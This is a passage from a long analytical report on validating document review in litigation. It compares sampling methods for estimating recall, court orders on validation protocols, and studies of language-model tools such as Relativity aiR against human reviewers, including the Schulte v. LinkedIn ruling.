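Many parties draw only the sample of unread documents. They take the reviewers' 250,000 responsive labels as correct, add the estimated 80,000 that nobody read, and calculate recall as

250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%.

Chance affects this figure because the expert read only 2,000 of the four million unread documents. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 1.39% to 2.61% for the share of unread documents that are responsive, or 55,000 to 105,000 documents. The corresponding interval for recall is about 71% to 82%. A lawyer could present this as a careful result with a proper margin of error.

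With all three samples, the calculation becomes

225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%.

The 95% interval for this estimate is about 35% to 40%, more than 30 points away from the first interval. A larger sample of unread documents wouldn't bring the two closer. If the expert read 200,000 documents instead of 2,000, the first interval would narrow to between 75% and 76%. It would look even more convincing but still be about twice the correct figure.

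Almost all of the difference comes from responsive documents that reviewers read and rejected. Correcting only the 25,000 documents they wrongly accepted would lower recall from 76% to 74%. But the reviewers also rejected 300,000 responsive documents, and a sample of unread documents can't contain any of those.

The imaginary reviewers recognised only 225,000 of the 525,000 responsive documents they read, or 43%. Grossman and Cormack's estimates for the professional reviewers at TREC were even lower on two requests. Forrest suggests that errors on this scale might occur if the instructions change during a review, if new kinds of documents arrive, or if many reviewers leave. Grossman and Cormack suggest that in a typical review perhaps 10% of rejected documents are responsive. In the example, that would be 75,000 documents, and recall would be 59%, still 17 points below the figure from the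 unread documents alone.

The party can avoid this mistake without sampling each group separately. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simple random sample of the whole collection in most cases. In a sample of 3,000 documents from this collection, about 363 would be responsive, and the review would have correctly selected 135 of those, which again gives 37%. The interval would be wider, about 32% to 42%.

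### An Irish lawsuit reviewed twice

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate on real documents from a lawsuit over the accounts of a large failed insurance company, in which the plaintiff claimed about $1 billion. The case involved more than 300 million documents, and the study used 169,000 from three of the company's administrators. The researchers combined the opponent's 55 requests into ten broader ones.

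The researchers paid ten experienced barristers commercial rates to review the documents twice for each request, once with Grossman and Cormack's CAL program and once with a leading provider's program. They left a gap between the two reviews to reduce the effect of memory.

For the provider's program, the barristers followed the provider's recommended test and read a sample of the unread documents. An independent reviewer then read the same sample. In the last test, the independent reviewer read up to 5,600 documents per request without seeing any earlier labels. These documents came from everything the two reviews had accepted, rejected or left unread. The case settled before the researchers could complete this last test for four requests. The table shows recall for the other six.

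| Request | Provider: unread sample, original reviewers | Provider: unread sample, independent reviewer | Provider: blind sample of all groups | CAL: blind sample of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 81% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 87% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 78% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 59% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 93% |
| Average | 70% | 69% | 52% | 76% |

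On five of the six requests, the provider's test gave a recall estimate 16 to 36 points higher than the blind sample did. On request 4, its estimate was 14 points lower.

O'Halloran and colleagues give several reasons for the high figures, including that the original reviewers knew they were checking leftover documents near the end of the job and expected to find nothing. The table gives this explanation only limited support. When the independent reviewer checked the same unread documents, the recall estimate was much lower on request 9 and much higher on request 7, but the average hardly changed. The average fell by 17 points only when the sample also included documents that people had already read. On these six requests, the original reviewers' mistakes seem to have mattered more than who checked the unread documents.

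The large swings on single requests are typical of samples with few responsive documents. In the ACEDS example, each responsive document in the sample of unread documents stands for 2,000 in the collection. If the expert decided that 20 of those 40 responsive documents were not responsive after all, the first recall estimate would rise from 76% to 86%.

The barristers' counts of responsive documents also cast doubt on the provider's test. On request 9, they marked about 1,100 documents responsive with the provider's program and about 2,400 with CAL. If the provider's review had achieved 91% recall, only about 1,200 responsive documents would have existed.

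The comparison of the two programs needs more caution than the comparison of the tests. Grossman and Cormack, two of the paper's five authors, developed the winning program, and the team wanted to convince the court that CAL was no worse than the program their opponent was using. ACEDS takes the unnamed provider to be Relativity, which employs three of the five people who wrote the Ahmadia article. The provider has since changed its program.

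The stopping rule may also have affected the two programs differently. The provider's program filled 30% of each batch with documents that had middling scores or were drawn at random. If none of those were responsive, the responsive share of the whole batch would fall below 5% while 7% of the top-ranked documents were still responsive. The same rule would then stop the provider's review earlier than a CAL review.

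These doubts don't affect the gap between 94% and 65%, because both figures describe the same review with the same program. ACEDS reports a similar gap in a 2026 review, in which a sample of unread documents gave a recall estimate of 100% and a blind sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%.

### Comparing the review with another reader

Results from a blind sample of the whole collection still depend on who reads the sample. Grossman and Cormack expect two equally qualified reviewers to label about 30% of documents differently, so even a very good review will rarely score much above 70% or 80% against an independent expert. An opponent who sees a recall of 68% may think the party missed a third of the important documents, when the expert and the reviewers may simply have disagreed.

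In 2020, Grossman and Cormack suggested having two equally qualified teams each read the validation sample. One team's labels serve as the standard, and the other team's show how well people would have done by reading everything. Suppose the first team marks 100 documents in the sample as responsive. Of those 100, the technology-assisted review found 68 and the second team marks 70. The review's recall is then 68%, but reading every document would have achieved only about 70%.

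They knew of nobody who had done this in a real case. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, then presented two ways to build such a comparison into the review. Reviewers label some documents without knowing that their labels will be used to test the review, so they can't give those documents special care or assume that they are left over from the review. The paper illustrates both designs with documents from the Irish insurance case.

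These designs address whether technology-assisted review does as well as the manual review it replaces, a question people have asked since 2011. They also require more work, since a second reading of 2,400 documents takes about 48 hours at 50 documents an hour. And a party that matches manual review has only matched the reviewers it tested, so if they were careless, the comparison will make a careless review look acceptable.

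### Three court orders

Courts began to require samples of the whole collection in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation (No. 16-cv-08637), a price-fixing case in the federal court in Chicago. Maura Grossman, the special master (an outside expert the court appointed to help with the case), wrote the validation order of January 3, 2018. According to ACEDS, the order required the same three samples as in the example above, of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents.

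Grossman and Cormack later adapted the order into a model for other cases. It works like this:

1. The party draws 400 documents that its review marked responsive, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software left unread. If search terms removed documents beforehand, it draws another 1,600 of those.
2. It mixes the samples together, and a lawyer who knows the case labels every document without seeing its source, its earlier label or its score.
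3. The opponent receives a table of the results, the recall estimate and a copy of every responsive document that the party hadn't already handed over, except privileged ones.
4. The two sides discuss whether the review is complete, and go to the judge if they can't agree.

Recall of 70% to 80% suggests an adequate review under this model, but the parties also look at what the review missed. A thousand copies of a routine report may matter less than one unusual memo, so a review that misses a whole class of important documents is inadequate whatever its recall.

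The sample sizes are a compromise. The party can estimate the share of correct labels to within five percentage points from a sample of 400 documents. If none of the 1,600 documents sampled from the unread set is responsive, the true share of responsive documents in that set is probably no more than 0.23%. In a null set of four million, that could still be as many as 9,200 responsive documents.

Ahmadia and colleagues add a step to this kind of test. After the blind reading, they would show the expert the original labels, let her reconsider any disagreements, and log every change. This can correct real slips, but it can also lead the expert to persuade herself that the review was right. The log lets an opponent see how often she changed her answer to match the review.

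Two later courts imposed similar tests on parties that wanted to sample only unread documents. In March 2024, the court handling the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers (MDL No. 3084, Northern District of California) required disclosure of recall but set no minimum. ACEDS reports that the court then rejected Uber's proposal to sample only unread documents and required the three *Broiler Chicken* samples, in an order that ACEDS dates to May 3, 2024. ACEDS's footnote lists that order under the docket number of the other case, *Insulin Pricing*.

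On April 11, 2025, Magistrate Judge Singh of the federal court in New Jersey ordered a defendant in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* (No. 23-md-3080) to follow the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, including a sample from the full set of documents. She wrote that the defendant's own method risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

The main objection to such orders is that a court that prescribes the test takes over part of a choice that belongs to the party holding the documents. Under the Sedona principle that Judge Peck relied on in *Hyles*, that party chooses how to search them. Singh accepted the principle and said she was "reluctant to force a responding party to adopt validation metrics" that its opponent wanted. But she held that the party must still show that its method of checking is reasonable, and that this defendant hadn't done so on a limited record. Another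 party with better evidence might persuade a court to accept a different test.

Producing parties can also object to the burden, but the time needed to read the samples is a weak ground for objecting. The three *Broiler Chicken* samples contain 3,000 documents, which take 60 hours to read at 50 an hour, and a party that sampled only unread documents would still spend 40 of those hours. In the ACEDS example, reviewers had already spent 20,000 hours on the million documents they read. A bad result would create a greater burden, because re-reading the 750,000 rejected documents would take 15,000 hours. A party that samples only unread documents may never learn that it needs to do this.

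In 2015, Peck warned against holding software to a higher standard than manual review, and his warning also applies to these tests. Grossman and Cormack's model addresses this concern because it covers manual review too.

These orders don't bind other courts. Ahmadia and colleagues list two decisions that describe elusion tests as a useful check, *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) and *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023). Both came from the same federal district as *Broiler Chicken*. In February 2024, the court handling litigation over social media and teenagers told each party to take "reasonable steps to validate its review process" and let the parties choose the steps.

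The orders also rely on the expertise of only a few people. Grossman wrote the protocol that Singh adopted and co-wrote the Irish study, the main published comparison of the two tests. Forrest advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both later cases and cites both orders in his argument against relying on elusion samples alone. But regardless of who makes the argument, a sample that leaves out the documents people rejected can't measure how many of those rejections were wrong.

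## 2024 to 2026: language models as first-pass reviewers

A program that uses continuous active learning (CAL) can't learn what is responsive until people have labelled some documents. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label a document from written instructions alone. E-discovery companies now sell tools that use these models to do first-pass review.

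In three tests published between 2024 and 2026, language-model tools found 84% to 96% of the documents that senior lawyers considered responsive. Two of the tests also measured human reviewers, who found 55% and 64% but selected far fewer non-responsive documents than the tools did. People who sell the tools or use them for clients ran all three tests, and Cormack and Grossman dispute the most recent result.

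### From review instructions to prompt

Lawyers who manage a large manual review write a protocol that describes the case and explains which documents are responsive. It can run from a few pages to dozens. Omrani, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Bar* (2024), turned a protocol into a prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. Their system works like this:

1. Lawyers copy parts of the protocol into a template. These parts define responsiveness, list important people, organisations and terms, and describe the issues in the case. Instructions about privilege and personal information stay out, because irrelevant text can make the model less accurate.
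2. The software sends the model this prompt with the text of one document.
3. The model quotes passages that suggest the document is responsive and gives reasons for and against.
4. The model then scores the document on a short scale.
5. The software repeats this for every document and stores the scores, quotations and reasons in the review platform, where lawyers can read them.

The template puts the reasons before the score because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Software can check whether a quoted passage appears in the document, but it can't easily check whether the reasons are good.

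Lawyers usually revise the prompt several times. Ahmadia and colleagues (*13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference*, Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 2026) divide the work into three stages. The lawyers first try the prompt on a small, varied set of documents and change it where the model makes mistakes. They then measure recall and precision on a random sample. If the results are good enough, they run the prompt on the whole collection. In one project, described in *Case Study*, Emory used a first test set of 10 to 15 documents per issue, which an expert had chosen to cover the full range of responsiveness.

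The random sample used to test a prompt must consist of documents that the lawyers did not use to revise it, because a prompt revised until it works on 50 documents may not work on others. Lawyers can run this test before paying for the full review, whereas a party that hires contract lawyers learns how accurate they are only after paying them for much of the work.

A model may also label the same document differently on another run. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, call these variations minor and say that a model set to always choose its most likely answer is more consistent than a team of people.

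### A few scores instead of a ranking

A linear classifier gives nearly every document a different score, so a party can cut off the ranked list at any point, whereas a language model that uses a short scale gives thousands of documents the same score. Relativity's aiR for Review marks documents 4 (highly relevant), 3 (relevant), 2 (borderline), 1 (not relevant), 0 (junk) or −1 (error). The party's main choice is whether to include the borderline documents. Cormack and Grossman object that the tool provides no principled way to make this choice.

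A CAL program learns from every label, so it can pick up a new code name halfway through a review. A language model working from a fixed prompt doesn't adapt in this way. If lawyers discover a gap in the prompt, they have to rewrite it and run it again on the documents it may have mislabelled. However, the model needs no training labels, and lawyers can use the same prompt for documents that arrive late.

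### 2024: GPT-4 in a live lawsuit

Omrani and colleagues tested their system during an American lawsuit with 133,638 documents, of which contract lawyers had already labelled 118,534. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on a sample of 3,345 documents and later tried the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Senior lawyers on the case labelled 547 documents to serve as the standard.

These are the results for the documents that the contract lawyers had labelled. The overlaps come from the F1 scores.

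| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Overlap with senior lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 55% | 91% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% | 0.72 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 found far more of the responsive documents, partly because it selected most of the collection. The paper's counts imply that it marked about 72% of the documents responsive, when the true share was about 45%. Producing every document would have given 100% recall, 45% precision and an F1 of 0.62.

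The contract lawyers had an unfair disadvantage. When the senior lawyers set the standard, they could see both GPT-4's labels and the contract lawyers' labels, but only GPT-4 gave reasons. The paper acknowledges that the standard wasn't set blind, and defends this as the way senior lawyers normally settle disagreements.

The recall and precision estimates depend heavily on a few labels. The senior lawyers read 90 documents that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had accepted, and judged 38 responsive. Each of the 90 represents about 610 documents in the collection, so those 38 labels account for about 23,000 of the roughly 24,000 documents that the contract lawyers apparently missed. If GPT-4's reasons had wrongly swayed the senior lawyers on ten of the 38, the contract lawyers' true recall would be 62% and GPT-4's precision 53%.

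Seven of the eleven authors worked for Relativity and the other four for Redgrave Data. The study was part of developing a commercial product, and Relativity describes the system as an early version of aiR for Review. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

### A regulator's subpoena, reviewed again

The second test used real documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran aiR for Review on 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files (*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, 2026). All four authors are lawyers at Redgrave LLP, a firm that specialises in e-discovery and uses such tools for its clients.

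The authors based the prompt on the original reviewers' instructions and tried it on 50 documents. aiR and the reviewers disagreed on six, and two managers of the original review sided with aiR on five of them. But aiR had relied too much on certain industry terms, so the authors added to the prompt that these terms alone didn't make a document relevant. In a second set of 50, only four of ten disagreements were settled in aiR's favour, and the authors revised the prompt again to stop aiR relying on a single keyword.

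The model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, then labelled the 1,600 documents in about 35 minutes. A person reading 50 an hour would need 32 hours. Two lawyers who had led the original review split the same documents between them and labelled each one. They were instructed not to defer to aiR or to the earlier reviewers.

| aiR's label | Documents | Responsive according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
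| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If the party produces only the documents aiR marked relevant, recall is 469/559, or 83.9%, and precision is 84.7%. Adding the borderline documents raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. aiR has no setting between these two options, so a party that wants 90% recall from the tool alone has to accept the lower precision. These figures come from the version in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy. An excerpt released before publication gave recall as 89%.

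The table suggests that having people read the borderline and error documents would work better than either setting. Those documents included 78 of the 90 responsive ones that aiR didn't mark relevant. If people read all 384 and recognised 80% of the responsive ones, recall would be about 95%, and they would have read less than a quarter of the sample.

These strong results may not carry over to other collections. About 35% of the sample was responsive, which makes high precision much easier to achieve than when only 1% or 2% is responsive. The sample was also drawn to include every issue in the case. Because the two lawyers divided the documents between them, nobody knows how often they would have disagreed.

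aiR had trouble when the answer wasn't in a document's own text. One issue concerned only the year 2023, and aiR couldn't use the dates stored with the files. It marked 93 documents for that issue, but only 17 correctly. It also read each document alone, so it couldn't use a cover sheet that the database stored as a separate file. The text it received from checklists didn't show which boxes were ticked. The paper concludes that aiR's issue labelling wasn't effective for some of the company's specialised working papers.

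### The Redgrave comparison

In June 2026, Redgrave LLP published a working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, that compared aiR with people working from a ranked list. Keeling and Mangum were again among its authors. The study used 45,004 documents from the drug company Mallinckrodt, held in a public archive on the opioid industry. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not merely mention opioids or sales.

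Cimplifi, a document review company, supplied the human team. According to Keeling, in *Results Are In*, 24 people spent about 1,123 hours on the review over seven business days. Relativity's active learning program ranked the documents for them and learned from their labels. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that the reviewers didn't know they were in a study. The aiR review took one lawyer about 18 hours.

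A subject-matter expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing any earlier labels and marked 73 of them responsive. Cormack and Grossman give the results measured against his labels, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Reviewers and ranking program | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) |
| Precision | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) |
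| Human hours | 1,123 | 18 |

The recall intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain that difference. The precision figures are close enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

In the sample, aiR selected 224 documents, including 64 of the 73 responsive ones. The reviewers selected 120, including 47 responsive ones. Scaled to the whole collection, that is about 10,100 documents for aiR and 5,400 for the reviewers. Keeling acknowledges that aiR's larger selection would send more documents to people for possible review. Reading all 10,100 at 50 an hour would take about 200 hours, which the 18-hour figure leaves out. With those hours included, the saving in human time would be about 80%, still very large but below the 98% reported in Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, a page that promotes the study.

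Keeling attributes the low precision partly to low richness, which was 7.3%. Low richness does reduce precision when error rates stay the same. aiR wrongly selected 160 of the 927 non-responsive documents in the sample, or 17%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 63% at a richness of 25%, but only 5% at a richness of 1%. The 45,004 documents were a non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and Cormack and Grossman point out that, by Keeling's reasoning, aiR would do worse on the full collection, where they take richness to be lower. They doubt that low richness excuses the result, because technology-assisted reviews at TREC in 2009 had much higher precision at a richness of 1.5% or less.

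Relativity calls the study independent, and Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant. But Keeling presented the results on Relativity's blog, his firm uses the tool in its practice, and Cimplifi sells reviews that use AI. Relativity also sells both products compared in the study, so a poor result for the older one would have done it little harm.

### Why the reviewers' own check showed 100% recall

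The human review had passed its own validation test because a sample of the documents that the ranking program had set aside contained no responsive ones. The program therefore calculated recall as 100%, but the expert estimated it at 64% from a blind sample.

Cormack and Grossman's figures show where the other documents went. The program had placed 97.2% of the expert's responsive documents, or 71 of the 73, among the 34,409 that it gave people to read:

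| What happened to the expert's 73 responsive documents | Documents |
|---|---|
| Reviewers read them and marked them responsive | 47 |
| Reviewers read them and rejected them | 24 |
| The program set them aside | 2 |

The program's test could detect only the last two, because it sampled only the documents the program had set aside. Even if it had found both, the test would have counted all 120 of the reviewers' responsive labels as correct and given a recall of 120/122, or 98%.

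ACEDS quotes Redgrave's own, similar explanation that the 64% reflects the reviewers, quality control and preparation together, not the algorithm alone. But ACEDS inserts a phrase into the quotation that wrongly attributes the 64% to aiR.

The wrong labels seem to have done little damage to the program's ranking, although in principle they could also have taught it to rank similar documents lower. The program still gave the reviewers 71 of the 73, but the reviewers recognised only 66% of those 71.

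### Comparing like with like

The headline comparison of 88% with 64% mixes two kinds of review. The human result is filtered, because a document counted only if a reviewer had accepted it. The aiR result is unfiltered, because the tool's selection counted without a human check. Cormack and Grossman (October 2026) calculated recall for both tools under both conditions, using data that Redgrave had given them:

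| | Filtered by the first-pass reviewers | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 59.5% | 88% |
| Relativity's ranking program | 64% | 97.2% |

With the same treatment, aiR no longer leads. The reviewers limit every result in the first column, because no software can raise recall above 64% if they reject a third of the documents it finds.

The unfiltered figures are also hard to compare directly, because the ranking program reached its 97.2% by selecting 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, while aiR selected about 22%. Cormack and Grossman accept that it would not be sensible to produce so many documents. They therefore also compared the tools using gain curves, which show recall for any number of selected documents. They report that aiR did better than Relativity's ranking program at some points, but that its results were within the sampling error of the curves.

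Their argument shows that the study can't establish that language models find responsive documents better than ranking programs do. The original comparison is still useful, though. A party may buy aiR precisely to avoid relying on first-pass reviewers, and the filtered test relies on them. For a party choosing between the two processes exactly as Redgrave ran them, the relevant recall figures are 88% and 64%.

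But that party could instead let a ranking program make the final selection. Cormack and Grossman tested this with S-CAL, their method that learns from a limited number of labels. They trained it on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' labels and left out the documents in the expert's sample. Averaged over 20 runs, its results substantially matched aiR's, with or without the borderline documents. S-CAL could also continue to 100% recall, which aiR never reached.

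At 50 documents an hour, labelling 2,000 for S-CAL takes 40 hours, more than the 18 hours for aiR. The labels would cost about $1,600 at 80 cents each. Cormack and Grossman couldn't compare this with the price of aiR, because Relativity wouldn't tell them how much use a subscription includes or what extra use costs. As a rough guide, ComplexDiscovery gives a range of 11 to 50 cents a document for generative AI. At those prices, using it to label 45,004 documents would cost about $5,000 to $22,500, and labelling all 1.4 million would cost $154,000 to $700,000. The labelling cost for S-CAL would stay at about $1,600 if 2,000 labels were still enough for the larger collection.

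Cormack and Grossman have their own interest in the result, since they developed both S-CAL and the version of CAL they tested. They ran S-CAL after Redgrave had published its scores, and the comparison relies on the same 73 responsive documents. They also warn that the study covers one matter, one team and one set of prompts, which Redgrave keeps confidential. The press has covered the opioid litigation extensively, so a language model's training data may include more about this case than about an ordinary dispute.

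### Agreement with one expert

Recall and precision in the Redgrave study measure how well two sets of labels match a third. The formula from earlier, F1 = 2J/(1 + J), makes this easier to see. The reviewers and the expert both marked 47 documents responsive, and at least one of them marked 146 (120 + 73 − 47). Their overlap, *J*, is therefore 47/146, or 0.322, and

F1 = 2 × 0.322 / 1.322 = 0.487.

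The published recall and precision give the same result:

F1 = 2 × 0.644 × 0.392 / (0.644 + 0.392) = 0.487.

Cormack and Grossman report the overlaps below, and the formula gives the F1 scores:

| Compared with the expert | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass reviewers | 0.322 | 0.49 |
| aiR, with borderline documents and errors | 0.275 | 0.43 |
| aiR, without them | 0.421 | 0.59 |
| S-CAL | 0.361 | 0.53 |

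At the setting that produced the headline result, aiR agreed with the expert slightly less than the reviewers did. It had higher recall because it marked three times as many documents responsive as the expert did. If aiR were the standard, the expert would have 28.6% recall and 87.7% precision, and their overlap would be the same.

With the borderline documents excluded, aiR's agreement with the expert was the highest in the table. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the tools are comparable, and with only 73 responsive documents, the differences may well be due to chance. But their figures give no reason to think that aiR's judgment was worse than the reviewers'.

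They also call the disagreement between the expert and the reviewers normal, because overlaps between professional reviewers in the studies they list ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. They omit Barnett and Godjevac's seven groups, whose overlaps averaged 0.49. An overlap of 0.322 isn't unusual, but some groups have had considerably higher ones.

*Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert* reports the Redgrave results. Showing that a tool is nearly as good as an expert requires measuring how closely two experts agree, but only one expert labelled the Redgrave sample. If a second expert had an overlap of 0.42 with him, aiR at its stricter setting would already be at expert level, whereas if the overlap were 0.80, aiR would be well below it.

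### Did the model correct the expert or persuade him?

After the blind test, the expert re-read 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and aiR had selected, this time with access to aiR's reasons and quotations. He changed ten labels to responsive. *Gen AI TAR*, by the analyst Neil Cameron, reports that the expert also moved six others to "borderline". He therefore changed or softened 16 of the 151 decisions, or about 11%.

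Keeling sees this as evidence that aiR can help experts find responsive documents they missed. He points out that the expert kept his original decision in most cases and so wasn't simply deferring to the tool. If all ten changes were right, the expert had originally found only 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%.

Accepting the ten changes hardly affects aiR's recall, which becomes 74/83, or 89%. The reviewers' recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten they had marked responsive. aiR's recall is therefore still higher, but the published intervals understate the uncertainty because they allow only for sampling error, not for errors in the expert's labels.

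Cameron doubts that anyone can tell whether the expert was right to change his mind about the ten documents. No second expert judged them, so aiR's reasons may have been correct or only convincing. Cameron thinks the study shows automation bias, the tendency to check polished work less carefully, but the evidence doesn't establish that. We would also expect ten changes among documents chosen for disagreement if a careful expert had made some mistakes the first time.

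The test was also one-sided, because the expert saw aiR's reasons only for documents he had rejected. It could therefore add responsive documents but never remove any. The sample contained only nine documents that he had called responsive and aiR hadn't selected, so showing him the reasons for those as well would have taken very little time.

Cameron proposes running the test in both directions, with an independent expert to judge the changes. The test would also need a comparison group, because experts change their minds even without software. Roger Christman, the Virginia archivist, disagreed with his own earlier labels on about a third of the emails he re-read. If the Redgrave expert had re-read half of the 151 documents without aiR's reasons, the difference between the two halves would have suggested how many changes were due to the reasons and how many to a second look. The independent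 expert would also have to work without the reasons, and could then say which changes were corrections.

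## 2025 and 2026: what courts require of language-model review

While researchers argued over how well language models review documents, lawyers were waiting for a judge to accept the practice, as they had once waited for a ruling on predictive coding. In January 2026, LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicted that language models would not largely replace traditional review for responsiveness that year, but that courts would begin to set rules for the new tools. Malhotra and Lombardo later recalled its line "We are not there yet, but we are knocking on the door" in *The Scaffolding*.

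In December 2025, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor ruled out AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. The tribunal had no general objection to AI that helps human reviewers under rigorous checks, but it doubted that language models could handle the complexity of that case.

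On June 30, 2026, Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, left in place LinkedIn's plan to let a language model make the final decision on whether each document was responsive. She also refused to make LinkedIn disclose the model's error rates.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid Premium service sued the company in January 2022, claiming that it had monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. By 2026, the parties were disputing the files of 19 custodians, the people whose documents LinkedIn had agreed to search. The parties' protocol for electronic documents required a party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents.

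On May 15, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings, or keyword queries, and said it would run Relativity's aiR on the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn told them that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR was making the final decisions, and that people were checking samples from each of aiR's categories. The strings had left 204,444 documents, which would take people about 4,100 hours to read at 50 an hour.

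The plaintiffs then asked Beeler to forbid the keyword filter and require aiR review of all the custodians' files. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's work.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes Beeler's reasons for denying both. On the filter, she wrote that the plaintiffs objected to using search strings at all but hadn't shown that these 25 were deficient. Nor had they claimed to have raised any concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the strings. Had they shown that the strings were too narrow, she added, their concern "might be warranted".

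She also considered the burden on LinkedIn, which would have to pay for processing, hosting and human review. Two custodians had about 800 gigabytes of files, so 19 with the same average would have 7.6 terabytes. Beeler cited *Biomet* and a 2020 decision, *Livingston v. City of Chicago*, both of which had allowed keyword filtering before TAR. She ordered the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if they couldn't agree. As of early August, ComplexDiscovery had seen no report of a further order.

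Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the request for the error rates. First, she called aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review", and the protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use such a method. LinkedIn had disclosed more than that. Second, courts discourage "discovery on discovery", in which one side investigates the other's document search instead of the facts of the case. Under *Taylor v. Google* (2024), a party that wants such an investigation must point to a specific deficiency in what it received.

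The only deficiency the plaintiffs named was the number of documents the search strings left, 204,444. Beeler was right that this number proves little, because the strings could be well chosen or far too narrow, depending on how many responsive documents they removed.

### What nobody challenged

Andrew Peck, a retired judge now at the law firm DLA Piper, co-wrote the firm's article *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026). The article calls *Schulte* the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions, and notes that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned that use.

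This makes *Schulte* weak evidence that a court would approve the practice over an objection. Beeler ruled on the filter and the error rates and didn't have to decide whether aiR found enough of the responsive documents. Her order doesn't bind other courts, and another plaintiff might bring evidence of missing documents or poor search terms.

*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) lists other questions the order leaves open. Courts generally treat lawyers' instructions to human reviewers as protected work product, but they may not treat prompts the same way. An opponent might also ask for the reasons aiR writes for and against each decision.

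### Two filters in a row

In LinkedIn's process, a document had to match a search string before aiR could mark it responsive. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) points out that each filter misses some responsive documents. Their combined recall is

share of responsive documents the keywords keep × share of those the model selects.

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 responsive documents. Keywords with 50% recall keep 5,000 of them, and a model that finds 70% of those selects 3,500, so overall recall is 35%. If people then check the selection and recognise 80% of the responsive documents in it, recall falls to 28%.

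A better model can't recover documents that the keywords removed. If the keywords keep only half of the responsive documents, even a perfect model would leave recall at 50%. If they keep 80%, the model must find 94% of the responsive documents that remain to reach 75% recall overall. If they keep only 70%, no model can reach 75%.

This calculation requires the model's recall on the documents that the keywords kept. If the 70% came from a test on the whole collection, overall recall could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how many relevant documents both filters miss. It would probably be above 35%, because documents that use the expected words should also be easier for the model to identify.

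Keyword filtering does save a lot of money. Suppose the 10,000 responsive documents are in a collection of two million, and the keywords keep 200,000 documents in total. With or without the filter, the model finds 70% of the responsive documents it reads and wrongly selects 5% of the others:

| | Keywords first | Model reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the model reads | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
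| Responsive documents selected | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| Non-responsive documents selected | 9,750 | 99,500 |
| Overall recall | 35% | 70% |
| Precision | 26% | 7% |
| Model cost at 11 to 50 cents a document | $22,000 to $100,000 | $220,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Hours for people to check the selection | 265 | 2,130 |

Without the filter, recall doubles, but the model costs ten times as much and people spend eight times as long checking the documents it selects. Cheaper models would not reduce the checking time. Beeler's concern about the burden was therefore reasonable, though in a large enough case the extra 3,500 documents could be worth the money.

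Holland & Knight (2026) report that prosecutors sometimes insist that companies use generative AI before narrowing a collection with search terms. The firm objects that companies reasonably use AI to reduce the cost of discovery, not to expand its scope. *Schulte* supports that position for the volumes in LinkedIn's case. But ComplexDiscovery notes that Beeler didn't rule out that falling AI costs could change the balance in another case.

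A party can test its keywords without running the model on the whole collection. In the example, the keywords removed 1.8 million documents, of which 5,000 were responsive. A random sample of 1,600 removed documents, the size Grossman and Cormack use in their model order, would contain four or five responsive ones and take 32 hours to read. The estimate would be rough, but it would show the party that thousands of responsive documents might be missing. Such a sample could also have given the *Schulte* plaintiffs the evidence they lacked, but only LinkedIn could draw it.

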